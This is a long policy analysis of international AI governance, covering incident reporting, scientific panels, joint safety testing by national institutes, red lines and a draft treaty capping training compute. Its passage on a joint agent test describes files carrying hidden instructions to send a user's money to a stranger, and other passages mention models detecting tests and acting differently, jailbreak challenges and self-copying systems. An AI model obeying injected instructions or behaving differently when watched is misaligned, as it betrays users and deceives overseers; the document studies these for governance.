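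Even with such lists, AI incidents would be harder to report than nuclear accidents. Neighbouring countries can detect radiation that crosses their borders, as Sweden did, but a break-in by an AI agent may look like an ordinary crime, so a government that kept quiet might never be caught. Private companies also run most AI tests and know most about what goes wrong, whereas governments controlled the nuclear weapons covered by the 1971 agreement.

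Information about AI incidents is more sensitive than information about nuclear accidents. Knowing the wind direction near a damaged reactor helps neighbouring countries protect people and gives them no military advantage, but an account of how a model broke into a network can reveal a new weapon or an unrepaired flaw. Nuclear accidents serious enough to report are also rare, so officials can treat each one as exceptional, whereas AI developers may have several incidents in a summer.

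A hotline is useful only if someone answers it. Operators in Washington and Moscow tested theirs around the clock, but communication between Washington and Beijing has been less reliable. Lim and Kok note that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A government that wants to show anger may refuse to talk when an explanation would be most useful.

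Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University whom Lim and Kok interviewed, argues that the proposed channel has the advantage of not requiring the two sides to trust each other's intentions. In his view, they need only recognise that they are vulnerable to the same dangers. He would begin with named contacts, a classification of incidents and emergency procedures. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, agrees that the channel would be easy to achieve but doubts that it would do much to reduce competition. Both views are plausible, since a working channel could stop an accident from turning into a crisis even if both countries kept competing. It would make accidents less likely only if the governments also learned from the reports.

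### International scientific reports

Two states that agree on the facts can still compete, but disagreement about the danger makes restraint much harder, as it did in Roussel and colleagues' model. A trusted scientific assessment could bring their estimates of the danger closer without requiring either state to reveal what its own AI systems can do.

Governments at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, the first large assessment of its kind. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, and about a hundred experts contribute to each edition, with an advisory panel nominated by some thirty countries and by organisations including the UN and the EU. The report summarises research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and on how well safeguards work, but makes no policy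 recommendations. The United States and China both supported the first edition, but the United States did not endorse the second.

The report shows every government the state of published research. For example, the 2026 edition describes evidence that some models can detect when they are being tested and behave differently, which would matter to a state relying on a rival's test results. Chinese and American officials can both read this without learning about the other country's unpublished work. The report therefore helps states understand the dangers they share, but it does not show whether a particular rival is taking a particular risk.

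The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives the United Nations its own assessment of AI. Its 40 members come from 37 countries and include physicists, doctors, economists, a philosopher and a journalist. They took up their posts in February 2026 and wrote their preliminary report in about a month and a half. At the United Nations briefing in July, a reporter asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine new models before release. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, replied that recommendations would politicise its work and harm its ability to provide evidence. Governments are supposed to draw their own conclusions in the separate Global Dialogue.

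His co-chair, the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, described the findings as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Because 40 people had to agree, the most disputed claims needed the most evidence and negotiation to be included. This makes the report harder to dismiss as alarmist and gives the US and Chinese governments a common minimum to start from. It also means that dangers experts disagree about, such as losing control of AI systems that do not yet exist, may receive less attention than they deserve.

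The panel's independence is disputed. The General Assembly appointed its members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegation said that the panel overreached the UN's mandate and that the selection of its members was opaque. It also warned against giving authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. The rules reduce that danger by allowing no more than two members of any nationality, and the panel has two Americans and two Chinese. This limit does not ensure independence from the industry. Wang Jian, one of the Chinese members, founded the cloud computing business of Alibaba, which is among the companies that American agencies accuse of copying American models.

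The American objection is strongest against bodies that make decisions, and the panel does not make any. A biased panel could still mislead governments through its choice of evidence, but Washington's refusal to help appoint one would do little to prevent this. Agreement between the panel and the *International AI Safety Report* is also weaker confirmation than two separate investigations would provide, because Bengio helps lead both and both rely heavily on the same published research.

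Both groups also work more slowly than the technology changes. Bengio called this an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers need evidence before they act but the evidence arrives late. The UN panel's report has figures only up to May 2026, so it could not cover the break-ins that July. The panel's members also cannot require a company or a ministry to open its records. They cannot see a rival state's secret computing clusters, unreleased models or military systems unless someone discloses them.

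### Company reports under the Hiroshima process

Developers know much more about their own practices than an outside panel can learn. In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 agreed on the Hiroshima process code, a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Since February 2025, companies have been able to report through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, on how they apply the code. The reporting questionnaire covers subjects such as how a company identifies and tests for risks, protects its models from theft, handles incidents, labels AI-generated content and invests in safety research. The OECD publishes the answers, which companies are meant to update regularly.

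Unlike the scientific reports, these answers cover named companies. A foreign government can learn from them whether a developer uses outside testers, who inside the company is responsible for safety, and whether there is a procedure for reporting flaws. Sharing this information is unlikely to speed up a rival, because it does not show how strong the company's models are.

But a company can describe an excellent testing procedure without disclosing that its latest model failed the tests. The questionnaire does not require companies to publish detailed results, list every incident or describe unreleased models, and the OECD does not check the answers for accuracy. A company could have described its rules for isolating models under test in a spring report, and readers would still have had no warning that the isolation would fail in July.

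The first twenty organisations whose reports the OECD published under the framework, in April 2025, included OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic but no Chinese frontier developer. The Chinese government can therefore read how the main American companies describe their safety work, while the US government gets no comparable answers from DeepSeek or Moonshot AI. Chinese companies could fill in the same questionnaire without revealing much, although their government may be reluctant to have them report through a scheme that the G7 designed without China.

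## Common safety standards and joint testing

A government can use companies' safety tests to compare their models only if the companies tested them in the same way. Common standards would make such comparisons possible. States might agree only on terms for describing risks, or they might go as far as agreeing on how much risk a company may take. So far they have made some progress on shared terms and testing methods, but almost none on limits on risk.

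### Four degrees of commonality

Suppose the British and Japanese AI safety institutes each want to know whether a new model would help an amateur make a biological weapon. They cannot ask anyone to make one, so each gives 200 volunteers a harmless laboratory task that requires similar skills. Half may use only the internet, and the other half may also use the model. Without the model, 10 out of 100 succeed, and with it, 20 out of 100 do. Researchers call this increase "uplift".

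| Degree of commonality | What the two institutes must agree on | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary | What "uplift" and "amateur" mean, and whether "the model" includes the filters around it | How each institute tests |
| Shared test methods | The task, the volunteers, the time allowed, the model's settings and how to score a half-finished attempt | Whether either trusts the other's work |
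| Mutual recognition of results | That each will accept the other's result without repeating the test, and which records it may inspect | What each government does about the result |
| Shared limit on acceptable risk | The uplift above which no company may release a model | How each government enforces the limit |

Without a shared vocabulary, one institute could report a rise from 10% to 20% as an uplift of ten percentage points, while another reported the same result as an uplift of 100%. Mutual recognition takes more trust than a shared method, because an institute might test a company from its own country less strictly. A shared limit is a political choice, because a government that expects a model to speed up vaccine research may tolerate more uplift than one that does not, and better testing would not settle that disagreement.

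Chance also affects the results, even when the methods are identical. With 100 people in each group, the margin of error on the ten-point difference is about ten points, so the true uplift could be anywhere from about zero to about 20 points. If the limit were five points, neither institute could tell whether the model exceeded it. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin would still be about three points.

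The United States is still working out how to run such tests. Its standards agency, NIST, has asked for public comments by 22 February 2027 on a draft, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*. "SI" is the administration's own term for AI, so even the terminology is not fully shared.

### Why institutes get different results from one model

The American, British and Singaporean institutes compared their methods in autumn 2024 by testing the same model, Meta's Llama-3.1 405B. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes two sets of results that differed for separate reasons.

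On a test of school mathematics, Singapore first found that the model answered 89.9% of questions correctly, while Britain measured 94.8% and the United States 96.4%. Singapore's and the United States' results differed even though both had given the model the same eight worked examples. The three teams exchanged code and read the model's answers together. They traced the gap to how their software extracted the final answer from the text and how much the model was allowed to write. After corrections, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2%.

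On a reading test that included unanswerable questions, the model scored 73.3 in Britain's test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 82.7 in the American one. The scale penalises both wrong and missing answers. No error explained the gap, and the teams had deliberately written different instructions. The Americans told the model to reason step by step and spent longer refining their prompts, while the British and Singaporean teams gave it basic instructions.

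If this had been a test of a dangerous skill with a limit of 80, the model would have passed in London and Singapore and failed in Washington. Which result is more useful depends on whom the government is worried about. A test with basic instructions could understate the danger from a determined attacker, who would also experiment with prompts, but it might be more realistic for estimating what casual users could do. Institutes therefore have to agree on the purpose of a test before they can agree on the method.

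### The network of institutes

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments agreed to link their AI safety institutes in an international network. The network first met in San Francisco that November. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

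In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name, renaming it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). The United Kingdom took over as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new focus to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name fits the members' work, since institutes can agree on how to measure a model without agreeing on whether it is safe.

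The members announced eight points of agreement after their meeting in San Diego that month. They want evaluators to state a test's purpose in advance, describe it well enough for others to repeat it, check the transcripts for faults and report how uncertain the results are. They also want headline findings that non-specialists can understand. They left open how much evaluators should publish when a method could help someone reproduce a dangerous capability, and how to test a whole AI system rather than the model inside it. The eight points do not oblige members to accept each other's results or to set a limit.

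In July 2026 the network published NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide to best practice. The American institute, CAISI, had issued its own draft on the subject some months earlier and considers many of the points agreed in San Diego to reflect its work. Its parent agency, NIST (2026), announced that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. Other members may do the same with less publicity. Whoever drafts a common method can favour tests that suit its own companies, which is a reason to publish the methods and let outsiders criticise them.

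### A joint test of AI agents

The network's third exercise, in July 2025, concerned AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists participants from eight countries and the European Commission. The United States, which had helped lead the first exercise, is not listed.

Singapore led the part of the joint testing on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes translated 156 English tasks into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. They gave the tasks to two unnamed models, a larger one with private weights (Model A) and a smaller open-weight one (Model B). Some tasks were openly criminal, such as finding a fake passport, and an agent passed only if it refused outright. In others, a harmless request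 led the agent to a file with a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent passed if it did the work and ignored the hidden instruction. A few tasks were ambiguous, and a careful agent would ask a question before acting.

On average, Model A passed 46% of the tasks and Model B passed 23%. Depending on the language, Model A's pass rate ranged from 33% to 57% and Model B's from 14% to 35%. In an earlier exercise with ordinary conversations, other models reached pass rates of about 99% at best. Model A did best in English, but Model B did not, so the results do not show that safeguards are generally stronger in English.

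These figures are too rough to rank languages. Each model did each set of tasks only once, and with 156 tasks the margin of error is about eight points. Different people marked different languages, and some translated tools did not work. The pass rate also depends on competence as well as safety, because an agent could fail a harmless task by using a tool badly. About 30% of the harmless tasks in English ended in such failures. At least seven times in English, an agent seemed to recognise that it was in a simulation, and in one case it created a false identity while advising people to do this only responsibly.

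The institutes also checked whether AI models could do the marking. Two judge models disagreed with the human markers in about 23% and 28% of cases, usually because the models were too lenient. For instance, they rated a task that involved moving money out of stolen accounts as harmless, while the human markers considered it a crime. In Mandarin, however, both judges were stricter than the human markers. An institute that relied on them could therefore conclude that a model was less safe in Mandarin when only the marking had changed.

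Britain led a second part on hacking skills, in which the testers changed one setting at a time. Doubling the amount of text that two open-weight models could process per attempt produced almost no extra successes. More randomness in the output made one model less accurate and hardly affected the other. In 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, the models had run into faults in the test computers, so a low score did not necessarily mean a model lacked the skill. A state would need the transcripts as well as the score to judge whether a rival's model was dangerous.

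### Where China takes part

No Chinese institution belongs to the network, so China has no say in its methods, and Chinese institutes have not practised joint testing with the members. Joint testing is how the Singaporean error was found. Chinese researchers can still read the network's published methods, and the British and American institutes regularly test Chinese open-weight models.

Chinese experts have a larger role in the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities that grew out of meetings in Singapore in April 2025 and May 2026. The 2026 edition (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) has more than a hundred contributors from 13 countries. Five of the 14 members of its steering committee work at Chinese institutions. The contributors include staff of Alibaba, Huawei, the Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT, a research academy under China's industry ministry. Others come from the British,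 Japanese and Korean institutes, the EU's AI Office, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The contributor list includes no US government body.

Experts from rival countries can agree on which problems need research. Such agreement does not commit their governments, and Bengio and colleagues describe their document as a scientific consensus, not a policy. China also has its own voluntary scheme. In 2024, CAICT published safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies had signed.

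### What rivals can share safely

In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It could share them because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked, and both sides were safer if neither had an accident. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to introduce its question about AI. It considers four dangers in any joint project: advancing AI capabilities everywhere, helping the rival catch up, exposing other secrets, and giving the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a flaw in shared software.

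Bucknall and colleagues consider verification methods a good area for rivals to work on together. For example, a technique for confirming how much compute a company used in a training run is unlikely to improve anyone's models. The main dangers are that developers of the technique might need to study a rival's hardware, and that one side could build in a secret way to cheat. They suggest reducing the risk of cheating by publishing the code and paying people to find flaws in it.

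Risk-management standards are even less likely to leak capability, because they mostly record what both sides already know. Two rivals could agree on what counts as an AI incident, or on the steps a company should take when a model crosses a danger threshold, without showing each other a model. They could also agree on how well a company must protect its weights while keeping the details of their own defences secret, as countries already do with international standards for cryptography. The danger is mostly political, because states and companies try to write standards that favour their own industries, and trade rules can then oblige other countries to use them.

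Evaluations are harder to share. A good test of a dangerous skill has to bring out the best a model can do, and the techniques used for this can also make the model more useful. Asking a model to think step by step, for example, began as a way of getting better answers and is now part of how some models work. The list of tasks in a biological weapons test might also reveal which steps in making a weapon are hardest, and a hostile developer could use the scores to track its progress. Tests for false or biased content do not have these problems, and neither does most research on statistics, such as how many volunteers a study needs.

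The fourth area is infrastructure. Rivals can share testing software at little risk, but they could use a jointly owned cluster of chips to train dangerous systems.

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that rivals can more easily work together on verification and risk-management standards than on evaluations and infrastructure. They base this judgement on examples and did not measure how much information leaked from past projects. They also did not weigh the benefits of cooperation, so a project they rank as risky might still be worth doing.

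The Singapore Consensus is more optimistic than the paper by Bucknall and colleagues. Bengio and colleagues cite that paper to support their view that research on AI risks is often in everyone's interest, and they write that sharing much of it has "little to no competitive cost". But their priorities include harder tests of AI systems' hacking skills and studies of biological uplift, which are among the evaluations that Bucknall and colleagues consider sensitive. Bengio and Bucknall contributed to both documents, so the two are not independent.

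Other items on the Singapore list are easier to share, including filters that remove weapons-related material from training data, ways to permanently remove dangerous knowledge from open-weight models, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. A training-data filter takes knowledge away from a model, so a rival probably couldn't use one to get ahead. The exact list of what to remove could still guide someone looking for that material.

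Rivals could test models for biological weapons capabilities without sharing their test tasks. They could agree on the definitions, the size of the study and the form of the report, and each could then use its own secret tasks. They would tell each other only whether a model was above or below an agreed level, so neither would learn exactly how capable the other's model was. But each side would have to trust that the other's tasks were difficult enough.

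### From Bletchley to the Paris Call

The United States and China were both among the signatories of the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023. The signatories agreed that many AI risks are international and call for cooperation, but they did not agree on any tests or limits.

In Seoul the following May, ministers from 27 countries and representatives of the EU restated their shared aims. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), made more specific promises. Each would publish a framework explaining how it identified risks, what level of risk it considered unacceptable, and what it would do if a model reached that level. Because each company set its own threshold, one could accept a model that another would withhold.

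Standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) mostly cover vocabulary and management. ISO/IEC 22989 defines terms, and ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, describes how an organisation should assign responsibility for AI, assess its risks and keep records. Outside auditors can certify companies that follow ISO/IEC 42001. Certification is evidence of orderly management, but the standard includes no test of how much an AI system could help someone make a biological weapon, and it sets no limit on that help. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) still lists terminology, test methods and risk management among the areas where people see an urgent need for standards.

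The newest declaration with government signatories is the Paris Call of 9 November 2026. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the first signatories were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but omitted the Japanese company Sakana AI, which the Canadian version had listed. The wording also differs slightly, as only the Dutch text includes verification among the matters that need immediate results.

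The signatories promise to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format, and work towards a shared classification of incidents. They see a role for the network of institutes in making results comparable. In the biological example, these commitments would cover vocabulary and methods. They would make mutual recognition easier, but the signatories do not promise it.

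Developers also commit to having a way to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. They make a weaker commitment to support outside testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices. A company could therefore refuse a test it considered inappropriate without breaking this commitment.

The declaration sets no common limit on risk. Signatories promise to comply strictly with standards that national authorities have set or recognised, so their obligations depend on where they operate. In the EU these include the duties under the AI Act, but in a country with no such standards, signatories have nothing to comply with. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thought the text was too weak, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although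 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions.

LaCasse reported on 4 December, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, that Google had joined Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia in signing the Dumfries House Principles. A British foundation drafted these ten principles for "human-centred" AI after a meeting with King Charles III. Companies can evidently choose among several pledges, and signing one is weak evidence that they would accept another.

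### Do voluntary standards settle at the lowest level?

Critics of voluntary standards argue that the least willing participant sets the terms. Suppose three companies negotiate a limit on biological uplift. One would accept a limit of 2 percentage points, another 5, and the last nothing below 20. If all three have to sign, the limit will be at least 20. This may be worse than no agreement, because the two more careful companies could relax their own rules and still call themselves compliant. The phrase "where appropriate" in the Paris Call looks like this kind of compromise, though the negotiations were private.

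Supporters reply that binding rules need common definitions and tests, which take years to develop. A law against releasing models with "excessive uplift" would be hard to enforce if every company could choose its own volunteers and tasks for measuring uplift. In early 2026 NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices for valid and repeatable evaluations as "only beginning to emerge". If governments wait for a crisis before starting this work, they will have to write laws without common definitions and tests.

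At the AI summit in Seoul, companies promised to set risk thresholds in advance, and the EU's code of practice under the AI Act now includes much the same commitment. Within about two years, a voluntary promise became part of how companies comply with a binding law. But companies still choose their own thresholds, which was the main weakness of the Seoul promises.

The objection is strongest against limits, because a stricter limit directly reduces a company's sales or delays its work. Companies have less reason to resist a common definition or a rule about reporting uncertainty. But they do have a reason to prefer easy tests, and the nine-point gap between the British and American reading scores shows how much the instructions alone can change a result. Independent institutes therefore need to write the test methods themselves, even if companies help.

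Bengio and colleagues believe that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that companies need stronger incentives and more accountability to adopt them. They consider the science of preventing sexual images of children fairly mature, and see the main obstacles as insufficient standardisation and adoption, and safeguards that users can easily remove.

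## Treaties to limit dangerous development, and proposals to build AI jointly

Under the voluntary pledges, each company chooses how much risk to accept. Governments could make that choice instead, by treaty. Proposed treaties range from banning a few uses of AI to stopping every country from building more capable general-purpose systems. Other proposals would have states build advanced AI together instead of competing.

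### Red lines

A red line is an AI use or behaviour that an agreement would prohibit. At the United Nations in September 2025, Maria Ressa, who now co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, announced a global call for red lines. More than 200 politicians and scientists, including ten Nobel laureates, had signed it. They asked governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026 and to create an independent body to carry it out.

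The signatories left governments to choose the limits but offered examples. Some were uses of AI, such as mass surveillance or a role in nuclear warfare, and others were behaviours, such as a system copying itself without human control. A government can obey a ban on a use by giving orders, for example to keep AI out of its missile command. A ban on a behaviour is harder to obey because a developer would have to guarantee that its model never copied itself, even if someone asked it to, and developers cannot yet give such guarantees. A state that signed in good faith could therefore still break the agreement.

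A state gives up little by accepting a red line it has no wish to cross, but some of the suggested lines are contested. In 2026 the US Defense Department asked Anthropic to drop contract terms that ruled out fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, had told the Security Council days after the 2025 call that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies" to assert centralised control over AI. By early December 2026, governments had not adopted the kind of global agreement the signatories wanted. The nearest equivalents were the EU's list of banned uses and the US-Chinese understandings about human control of weapons.

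### Principles for a global framework

UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants governments to agree on common safety standards as well as prohibitions. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that at a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, he asked them to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. He suggested starting with safety measures, testing and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that AI companies should be accountable for their products, as makers of aircraft and medicines are. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) adds that he wanted common baselines for frontier systems and shared ways to verify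 their risks.

Participants in Barbados also wanted access to AI. They proposed that governments, businesses and charities pay for shared regional pools of AI chips. Countries with no frontier developers would give up little under a framework of limits, but they would get few visible benefits, so they may support one only in exchange for access.

A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which he hopes the G20 will agree while Britain holds its presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

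- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check whether developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The second and third guardrails resemble promises that some companies have already made, but the first could be far more demanding. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. If governments took the first guardrail literally, developers would have to stop until they had such proof, but it would change very little if treated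 as an aspiration.

Neither Guterres nor Burnham has yet named a numerical limit or a penalty. The institute planned to publish details of new standards before the G20 meeting in Miami in December. The US government may prefer to leave the matter to companies. In September, Trump gathered executives who signed an agreement relying mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

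### A UN convention and agency

A convention would turn such principles into law. In 2025 a council of former presidents of the UN General Assembly convened a panel of experts on AGI. The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025) lists Yoshua Bengio, the British computer scientist Stuart Russell and the Chinese policy scholar Lan Xue among the panel's members. The chair was Jerome Glenn, who runs the Millennium Project, a network that studies the future.

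The panel asked for a special session of the General Assembly and an observatory to track progress towards AGI and warn governments. It also wanted a system to certify AGI as secure and trustworthy, and a framework convention. It recommended only a feasibility study for the last step, an international agency, because it expected AGI to be far more complex to manage than nuclear technology.

A framework convention states shared aims first and leaves the obligations to later protocols. Governments protected the ozone layer this way. The Vienna Convention of 1985 set no binding limits on harmful chemicals, and the Montreal Protocol added them two years later. The approach lets countries sign before they agree on the details, but in two years AI developers can release several generations of models. Certification is difficult for a different reason. The panel wanted it to cover alignment with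 human values and the absence of deception, and no test can yet establish either.

A year later, the panel's supporters were still looking for governments to request the special session. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, a set of slides for the former presidents, Glenn (2026) attributes to Bengio a message that the UN's newer scientific panel had no working group on AGI. According to the message, some of that panel's members resisted discussing loss of control, including ordinary academics as well as people with ties to industry. If the UN's own experts disagree about this danger, governments are unlikely to create an agency to address it soon.

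### A draft agreement to halt superintelligence

In October 2025, a Statement on Superintelligence called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Tens of thousands of people signed it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty to show how such a ban could work. The institute is an American non-profit whose leaders believe that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. The treaty rests on a worldwide limit on compute, as does an earlier draft by Miotti (2023), *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*.

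Articles I to III of the draft forbid states from building superintelligence or allowing anything within their borders that materially advances towards it. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a system for that ability, so the limits on computing matter more in practice than the definition. The draft treats any unauthorised training beyond those limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. The United States and China would form the first Executive Council, which could act only if both agreed. Each could also veto decisions by the technical body that handles daily operations.

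**How much training is allowed (Article IV).** The rules depend on the compute a developer uses:

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer submits its code and data in advance, uses only listed methods, and needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
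| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

These limits are low. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. The EU's threshold for systemic risk is ten times higher, and the hypothetical model Heron would use 300 times the capped amount. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody can predict the scale at which a model becomes dangerous. People could keep using existing models.

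Under Articles V to VII, states would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips into declared facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Inspectors would also monitor chip factories, chip sales and how the chips were used. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. At the same efficiency, Huawei's Horinger campus, with the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, would perform 10²⁴ FLOP in three and a half hours. Inspectors would therefore have to watch large data centres continuously but could ignore a hobbyist's machine.

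**What researchers may study (Articles VIII and IX).** The compute needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year. If that continued, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need only 10²² in a little over four years, and its developer could train it without telling anyone. The draft therefore restricts research into more efficient training, better AI chips, and ways to train a model across many small sites. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to work on these subjects. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them.

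Under Article X of the draft, a state that suspects cheating can request an inspection at short notice. The suspected state must open the site within 24 hours of the Council's approval, but it does not have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. The Council must approve each inspection by consensus, and the draft does not exclude the suspected state from the vote. As written, China or the United States could therefore block an inspection on its own territory. The other side would then have to rely on its own intelligence services and on whistleblowers, who would be entitled to asylum.

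Articles XI and XII set out what follows a suspected breach. An accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, require the state to give up hardware, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence may take "protective actions" against another member or a non-member. These include hacking, seizing chips and bombing data centres. The member needs no prior permission, but the Council reviews the action afterwards. The other members promise not to retaliate.

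Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent, but it is of little help in the most important case. If the United States discovered a secret project in China, it would have to either tolerate the project or attack a nuclear power that had promised not to strike back. The threat of attack is more credible against smaller states.

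**How the rules change and how a state leaves (Articles XIII to XV).** The technical body tests the models that states are still allowed to train, and can propose tighter limits if those models become too capable. Only the Council can amend the treaty. A state may withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it must first hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After leaving, it could still face protective actions.

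While the draft was in force, nobody would build a more capable general-purpose system, so no state would have to fear that another would build one first. States would also stop creating new systems with conflicting goals, though existing models would keep theirs. Both effects would require the draft to cover the whole world. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

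They concede that the political will does not exist, and they suggest proceeding in stages, starting with joint declarations, secure communication channels and data exchanges. Delay weakens the plan. The draft focuses on training because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to do much to advance AI research themselves. In November 2026 Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. If existing models can do this, inspectors would also have to check how people use them, which is much harder than checking whether someone is training a new one.

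### When states could lift the limits

Most supporters of a halt want it to end one day. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for ending it, such as several years of success in alignment research, agreement among scientists that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks how states would know they had met such conditions. His survey of earlier treaties, on subjects from warships to the climate, found none that defined success and then ended when states achieved it. The treaties mostly set out how a dissatisfied member can leave.

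Finke judges each exit condition by four criteria. An accurate condition comes true only when the danger has really fallen. A verifiable one leaves no doubt about whether it has come true. A condition preserves sovereignty if a state can still change its mind, and it has precedent if earlier treaties used something similar successfully. His scores are:

| Exit condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
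|---|---|---|---|---|
| None; the limits are permanent | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed period | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| States agree on conditions later | Not scored | Not scored | High | Medium |

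(In his text, Finke calls the precedent for permanent limits low.)

The best choice depends on which criteria matter most. If low counts as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3, a fixed period has the highest total. Finke ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. If these are weighted 4, 3, 2 and 1, progress in preparedness has the highest total.

A fixed period is simple, but companies could spend it preparing to resume, and the danger might be no smaller when it ended. Preparedness, which for Finke includes both safety research and society's ability to cope, is closer to what states care about, but it is hard to measure. He describes an experiment in which testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model give harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded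 on all ten within five days, so a treaty that relied on the first result would have relaxed its limits too early.

Finke's high score for verifying an absence of incidents seems generous. One database he cites lists 370 AI incidents in 2025, while Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh reported more than 7,900 for 2024. States would first have to agree on what to count. Finke also points out that someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause incidents deliberately, and that a safe record under the limits would not show that AI would be safe without them.

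He recommends a combination. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions would have to cover loss of control, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If the members could not agree on conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. The option to let it end gives a state that wants to resume development a reason to reject every proposal.

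Finke's proposal would also let members leave with four months' notice, compared with 12 months in the draft by Scher and colleagues. He chose four months because a developer has built a frontier data centre that quickly, and he worries about an outsider catching up. Scher and colleagues worry more about a member leaving in order to race.

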